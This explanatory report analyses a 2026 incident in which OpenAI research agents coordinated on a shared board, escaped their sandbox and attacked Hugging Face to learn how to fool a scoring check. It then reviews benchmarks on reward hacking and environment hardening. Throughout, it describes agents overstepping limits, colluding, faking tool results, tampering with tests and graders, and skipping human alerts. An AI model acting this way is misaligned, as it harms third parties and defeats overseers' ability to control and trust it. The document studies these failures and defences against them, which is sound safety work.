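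Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's designers that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had given some of them far more room to reason than its products allow, and agents with more room were more likely to join the board. Hard tasks also keep agents running longer, which gives them more time to find the board, so the figures don't fully separate the effects of difficulty and time, though they still fit the earlier results on impossible tasks.

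Training had made this kind of search more likely. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library while seeing only how the original responded to test inputs. It found a weakness in the test setup, copied the hidden original into its answer and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

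OpenAI later searched the written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the research model and found that out-of-bounds probing had become more common as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

The research model had also been in training during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. Rebuilding the server erased the old messages but did not change the model, which may be why agents recreated the board so quickly. However, their tasks would have given them a reason to look for help anyway.

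### The check that agents expected

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR found that most of them had a different goal. Within hours of the main board's first message, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without carrying out the attack. They held back from simply submitting it because the task's instructions told them to use one specified flaw and warned that they would fail otherwise. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring program would check how they got the answer.

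The agents therefore set out to fool that check. Many hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scoring program worked. METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 of them as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. For about 60, it classified understanding the scoring program as the main motive.

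OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't include the check. The agents could have submitted their answers and passed, and OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores. A restriction that existed only in the agents' reasoning moved them from a simple exploit to a far more harmful one. A real check might have had the same effect, since the agents would have had the same reason to try to get around it.

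Some agents gave up their own chance of a good score to help the others, for example by ending their runs early so that the group could learn what happened when the scoring program started. A designer who assumes that every agent pursues its own score, as in the four-policy example, could underestimate what a group will try.

METR found that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. One agent paused because it was not authorised to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted a "GO" message. A few refused to take part. Another agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that proposed it obeyed.

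No agent in METR's data tried to alert a person, and only three to six considered it. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked. The faked results that METR examined were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive the scoring program rather than people.

These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. METR says it can't rule out errors or deliberately misleading analysis by the model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published study, although METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's repairs were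 adequate, so they can't confirm OpenAI's statements on those subjects.

### A bad sandbox, bad training or missing safeguards

One explanation is that OpenAI built the sandbox badly. Thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately shared one server, and that server had the internet access they lacked. OpenAI replies that it had tested the sandbox and that agents combined several previously unknown flaws to get out. That is a fair reply about the internet access, but the agents needed no flaw to use the message board, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in May and again in June.

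Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the monitoring was also inadequate, because OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week after it happened. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that many AI and cybersecurity experts thought the summer's incidents raised questions about OpenAI's practices.

The sandbox's flaws made it possible for agents to get out, but they don't explain why so many tried. In *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, which tests new models from a cybersecurity standpoint, argues that the models understood that OpenAI didn't want them to break out and hack another company, but did so anyway. METR's transcripts support this. Researchers interviewed in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) also said that better security controls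 alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents. OpenAI accepts that training contributed, and lists reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorised communication among the causes.

The remaining explanation is that OpenAI had reduced its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the company did this on purpose, to test the most the models could do. OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with the instructions and harness that its products use. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that the company checked.

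That is a large effect, but it might not be enough when so many agents run at once. If 3% of 20,000 agents would attack the infrastructure without the safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number from 600 to six. Even six could do serious damage, since one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and hundreds used what it shared.

The settings of this test also can't explain how the behaviour began, because the first notes date from May, when agents were doing ordinary training tasks with spreadsheets and protein data. Some safeguards could also have stayed on during the test. A filter that refuses to help with cyberattacks would spoil a test of cyberattack skills, but a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning would not. OpenAI says that the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be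 optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

These explanations are compatible. Training best explains why the agents kept looking for a way out, and the shared server best explains why they found one. If OpenAI had been monitoring the agents' reasoning, it could probably have stopped them much sooner than 19 July, eleven days after they regained internet access. The evidence on training comes almost entirely from OpenAI, but METR's study independently supports the role of the impossible tasks and the shared server.

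### What OpenAI changed

After 20 July, OpenAI stopped patching the package server and removed it completely from its research sandboxes. It blocked ExploitGym from running, required a microVM for every job in that environment and at first denied all outgoing connections. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives.

Under OpenAI's longer-term plan, high-risk jobs may not reach the internet directly or through another service, although some can use a controlled store of saved web pages. Each of these jobs runs behind two independent layers of network controls, so one flaw shouldn't be enough to get out. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. This comes closer to removing channels than the July repair did, but agents could still misuse any service that remains.

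OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. Serious alerts page staff at any hour, and they must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Some of the company's graders also now give credit to agents that correctly identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely, which addresses the pressure to cheat in a way that changing the server could not.

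OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened security. On 26 September, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that agents had escaped from a sandbox again the previous weekend and that OpenAI had stopped training again. The upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough to contain the agents.

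The second escape is strong evidence that the repairs left at least one way out. It doesn't rule out that the new controls stopped other attempts or prevented some damage.

Outsiders depend on OpenAI for such figures. In early September, the company said it was developing a framework for reporting misalignment incidents. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events, and that voluntary disclosure has its limits.

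## Experiments that harden the environment and count exploits

Benchmarks can provide exploit counts from before and after a repair, which are missing for OpenAI's incident. Researchers run many agents on the same tasks and count the exploits, then change the environment or the instructions and count again.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman directly tested hardening, which means changing an environment or grader so that known exploits no longer work. He tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model worked in a sandbox with a command line, Python and some files, but no network access.

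The tasks fall into four families. In data-pipeline tasks, the agent cleans event records and trains a model on them. In log-forensics tasks, it searches a service's logs for the cause of a fault. In performance tasks, it makes a program run faster, and in reconstruction tasks, it rebuilds a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps, which agents attempt separately or in chains where later steps depend on earlier results.

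A grading program outside the sandbox recomputes the correct answers. Separate software then searches the record of the agent's commands and files for six kinds of exploit.

| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Takes the answer from a nearby file that isn't part of the task |
| Tampering | Changes the code or settings that measure its work |
| Sequence manipulation | Skips a required step, often by making up its output |
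| Proxy gaming | Satisfies a shallow check, such as one that looks only at format |
| Special-casing | Writes answers for the known tests instead of a general solution |
| Denial of evaluation | Disrupts the grading, for example by crashing it |

In one log task, the agent had to extract certain request numbers from a 50 MB file. An honest solution took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file of grading data beside the task and copied the numbers from it in two calls. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

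Removing such files was one of four hardening measures. Another randomised file names or added a code that had to be carried from one step to the next. A third protected the grader by making its files read-only and rejecting malformed answers. The last checked that the agent had done each intermediate step.

Thaman says the unhardened version follows common practice and has no planted weaknesses. SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, also keeps its test files where agents can read them.

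### Four measures, alone and together

| Environment | Runs with an exploit | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 6.5% | – |
| Less file access | 4.1% | 2.4 |
| Randomised outputs | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Protected grader | 3.8% | 2.7 |
| Step checks | 4.4% | 2.1 |
| All four | 0.8% | 5.7 |

Agents completed 83.2% of tasks without hardening and 82.8% with all four measures, a difference that could easily be chance.

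Thaman's four measures together removed 5.7 of the 6.5 points there were to remove, but their separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, so the measures must overlap. For example, hiding a file of answers and checking the intermediate work might both stop an agent from copying. If exploits had simply moved whenever Thaman closed a route, the combined reduction would instead have been larger than the sum of the separate ones, because each measure alone would have achieved little.

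Some displacement could still be present. If each measure removed the same proportion of whatever the others left, the four together would leave

6.5% × 0.63 × 0.80 × 0.58 × 0.68 = 1.3%.

The actual rate was 0.8%, so the measures did somewhat better together than this predicts. Perhaps some agents switched routes when Thaman closed only one, and had no route left when all four measures were in place. But the result would look the same if the measures happened to cover different exploits. The gap is only half a percentage point, and every rate in the calculation has some sampling error.

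The total exploit rate after a single measure is consistent with different amounts of displacement. With less file access, the rate fell by 2.4 percentage points, to 4.1%. Perhaps exploits that depended on the missing files made up 2.4 points, and all of them disappeared. Or perhaps they made up 4 points, and agents found another route in 1.6 of those, which would make the displaced share 0.4. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the rate for each category after each measure, which Thaman doesn't give.

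Leakage made up 24% of all exploits, or about 1.6 of the 6.5 points, so reducing file access seems to have stopped more than leakage alone. This evidence is weak because Thaman classifies a run with several exploits by the most serious one, and leakage ranks low on that list, so the 24% may undercount leakage.

With all four measures in place, the software recognised an exploit in only 0.8% of runs. Even if every one of those exploits had moved from a closed route, they would equal only about 12% of the original exploits. Together, the measures therefore mostly removed the kinds of exploit that Thaman counted, rather than moving them elsewhere.

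### What the count could have missed

Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found only three false alarms. But agents in the hardened environment may have turned to new kinds of exploit, which the detection software can miss. Thaman therefore treats the exploit rates as lower bounds and expects hardening to become less effective as models improve unless designers keep updating it.

The agents also had little chance to adapt. Each had 15 minutes and one attempt, and no model had trained in the hardened version. A model gets many more attempts in training. When Beigi and colleagues blocked some weaknesses, their coding model switched to the remaining ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and others in which developers had to keep patching a training environment as new hacks appeared. The 12% limit may therefore hold only for models new to the hardened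 environment.

The steady success rate doesn't prove that agents replaced their exploits with honest solutions, either. Because the grader recomputed the figures, an agent could succeed by copying the right numbers but not by making numbers up. If most of the blocked exploits would have failed anyway, agents could have stopped cheating and still failed, with little change in the success rate.

The exploit rates that Thaman lists for the 13 models average 4.6%, but the hardening test starts from 6.5%, and the difference is unexplained. The test may have included more of the chained or harder tasks, where exploits are more common.

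### Hidden and read-only tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) counted exploits without having to recognise each kind. They altered the tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the written description. For example, a function that should return 2 might have to return 3 to pass. They told agents to follow the description and to stop if the tests were flawed. A program that followed the description could not pass, so every pass was a cheat, whatever method the agent used.

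The more realistic set contained 349 tasks from SWE-bench. With directly contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of them. The researchers found four methods:

- editing the tests
- writing special cases for them
- counting how often a test called the program and changing the answer accordingly
- redefining equality so that a wrong answer would count as a match

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs. GPT-5 and o3 varied their methods more, using each one in over 14% of their cheating runs.

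Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the original tasks, which they could solve honestly. The near-zero rate partly follows from the design, since an agent can't aim for a particular wrong answer it has never seen. An agent with a solvable task and hidden tests could still hand in invented results.

Thaman's chained tasks suggest this happens. Exploit rates stayed low in short chains and rose sharply at five steps. In every family, the fifth step is the first the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman argues that agents take more shortcuts when they can't verify their own work. Longer chains are also harder, so the hidden check may not be the only cause.

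Read-only tests were a compromise that restored performance on the original tasks and kept agents from passing by editing the tests. This worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing. Agents could still pass by writing special cases or redefining equality, because they do both in their own program. Zhong and colleagues don't break down the cheating in the read-only runs by method, so their results can't show how many agents switched from editing tests to writing special cases.

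On the SWE-bench tasks, agents with a command line, Python and a text editor also cheated more than agents with only a command line, and they solved more of the original tasks. A command line can already run Python and edit files, so the extra tools added almost nothing to what agents could do. Zhong and colleagues suspect that models cheat more with these tools because the tools resemble the setups used in training. If so, removing a tool can change how often an agent cheats even when the agent can still cheat in all the same ways.

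### Forbidding exploits in the instructions

An instruction doesn't block any actions, but it can greatly reduce cheating. On the simpler programming tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to follow the description and pass all the tests, but 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test. The same kind of change lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. The effect was much smaller on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%.

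Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested instructions in a wider range of work. Three of their eight settings involve programming or data entry, including the one with the missing article. The other five don't involve code:

- **Customer service:** an agent can leave out the link for rating its work when a customer is angry.
- **Email:** an assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it.
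- **Sales:** an agent one sale short of its quota can record an invalid sale.
- **Multiple choice:** in two settings, the prompt reveals that a wrong or harmful answer will score highly.

Restricting tools would help little in most of these settings. The sales agent, for example, needs its sales-recording tool for honest work, much as the support agent needs to be able to close tickets.

The researchers then told the models not to use that exploit. The exploit rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Exploit rates dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but less in the programming settings. The researchers note that their instructions named the exact exploit, whereas a designer in practice wouldn't know every exploit in advance.

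An agent that obeys one prohibition may look for an exploit the prohibition doesn't cover. *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, which plants exploits in text-based games, describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro played Wordle, guessing a secret five-letter word. The model found that the game accepted shorter guesses and filled in the missing letters from the answer. In its reasoning, it rejected this trick because the rules required five letters, but then it started looking into where the game stored the secret word.

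*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a similar shift. The researchers tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. One prompt told agents to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution. The harshest prompt also listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the harshest prompt. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, and four models cheated more than before.

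That shift, which looks like displacement, could happen without any agent switching from searching to probing. Suppose searching fell from 28% of runs to 3.5%, while probing stayed at 5%. Probing would go from a small part of the cheating to most of it, even though no more agents were probing.

Here too, the remaining cheating sets an upper limit on how much could have moved to other exploits. That limit is 8.5 points, about a quarter of the original 33. It applies to the average across models, not necessarily to the four that cheated more with the warning. The warning may have drawn their attention to exploits they would otherwise have missed.

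### When honest work becomes harder

Thaman also made harder versions of every task, with two to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and stricter formats. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. According to Thaman, the available exploits stayed the same, but all 13 models used them more often.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
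|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable on their own, but the pattern across all 13 is unlikely to be due to chance. Thaman's explanation is that agents exploit when the shortcut takes less effort than the honest work. Hardening adds effort to the shortcut, while a harder task adds effort to the honest work.

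Some of the changes in the harder versions, such as a shorter time limit or a stricter output format, are restrictions that a designer might use to control an agent. If Thaman's explanation is right, either could lead to more exploits. The experiment can't show this directly, because Thaman changed several things at once. The harder versions also contained more decoys, which Thaman elsewhere lists among the material that restricting file access should hide. The harder versions may therefore have offered slightly more openings for exploits as well as harder work.

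*Hack-Verifiable Environments* has a cleaner example in Wordle, where the researchers made honest play harder only by cutting the number of guesses in stages from six to two. They made two other games harder by adding disks to one puzzle and shuffling the tiles more in the other. Models generally cheated more as the games got harder, although each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs. Cutting the guesses in Wordle left the agent with fewer permitted moves, but it could still open the file with the answer.

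The researchers also made the exploit harder by hiding the Wordle answer deeper in the folders and finally encrypting it, and agents cheated less at each stage. This supports the idea that agents respond to the effort an exploit takes. The test can't show whether agents would switch to another exploit, because the planted file was the only one available.

The effort explanation can still hold despite the apparently conflicting result in *ImpossibleBench*, if what matters is how the exploit compares with the honest route. Zhong and colleagues expected more cheating on harder tasks, but models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy ones. Honest success was impossible at every difficulty level, so extra difficulty couldn't make cheating more attractive by comparison. It could make cheating harder, since an agent may have to understand a large program before it can fake a fix.

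OpenAI's agents fit the same pattern, since most of the tasks they discussed on the message board were ones that no OpenAI model had solved. Because of this pattern, a low exploit rate on easy tasks is a poor predictor of how an agent will behave on hard ones.

### Giving agents an honest way out

An agent given an impossible task can only cheat or fail unless the designer gives it another option. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by flagging the task for a person. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Agents did only slightly worse on the original tasks, so few of them seem to have used the option to avoid ordinary work.

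Letting agents resubmit after seeing which tests had failed had the opposite effect. The average success rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but the cheating rate on the impossible ones rose from 33% to 38%.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' option to skip or stop also helped some models more than others. Averaged over the data-entry setting and the two programming settings, exploit rates fell sharply for models from OpenAI and xAI but stayed about the same or rose slightly for the other developers' models.

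Adding an honest exit gives the agent one more permitted action. For GPT-5, this prevented more cheating than the strictest instructions did on the same tasks. The exit worked because it gave the agent an accepted way to finish, so it probably wouldn't help when an honest solution is available but cheating scores higher. Claude Opus 4.1's results suggest that it also doesn't stop an agent that pursues the score instead of taking the exit.

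### Counting exploits after a repair

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to repair faults in running business software, such as a chat system whose messages had slowed down. In an early version, the designers accidentally left out some requirements for submitting the work. Claude Opus 5 attacked the grading machine and ran its own code there.

The designers later had other agents try to game the tasks, and patched the holes this exposed. They also based the final checks on how the software behaved. After the agent finished, the checks restarted the affected service and confirmed that the repair still worked and that the agent had changed nothing outside its permitted scope. A temporary fix or a false report would fail these checks.

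In one trial of these checks, the designers used a fault that came back about once a second, so that no repair could last. Agents reported success in 11 of 17 runs, and the checks rejected all 11. The agents seem to have been mistaken rather than dishonest, because each had tested the system at a moment when it worked.

Fu and colleagues then ran 3,000 trials of the finished tasks and used four AI models to rate how suspicious each trial was. All four models scored 2,272 of the trials.

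| Judge | Suspicious or worse | Clear exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

The low rates in the last column are encouraging, but Fu and colleagues give no rate for the early version, so they can't show how much the repairs helped. The judges also disagree by up to 3.2 points, more than half the reduction that Thaman found from all four hardening measures. A researcher who used one judge before a repair and another afterwards could mistake the disagreement between judges for a sign that the repair had removed exploits or moved them elsewhere.

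A repair may also come too late if other agents have already seen the exploit. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

The effect also carried over to other tasks. When Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record of earlier work, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Closing the exploit on the original task would not have prevented this. A designer would also have to keep agents from seeing the cheat, or measure exploits on other tasks after the repair.

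### How much depends on the model

The models Thaman tested all faced the same tasks, but their exploit rates on the standard versions ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The closest comparison is between two DeepSeek models that started from the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on example answers, used exploits in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Their training also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

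Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had given one model further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and that model's exploit rate was 32% to 170% higher than the other's. The increase was much larger in programming, a common subject of such training.

Recent models differ even more. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, according to Gray Swan.

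These rates aren't directly comparable with Thaman's because the tasks are different and Gray Swan also counts actions that overstep a boundary without fooling a grader. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Because the models faced the same scenarios, the environment alone can't explain a spread of 62 points. The same restriction could remove many exploits from one model and almost none from another that rarely cheats. Thaman reports only the average effect of hardening, so readers can't see how it differed between models. A company that changes its model and tightens its sandbox at the same time would need to test the old model in the new sandbox to find out which change lowered its exploit rate.
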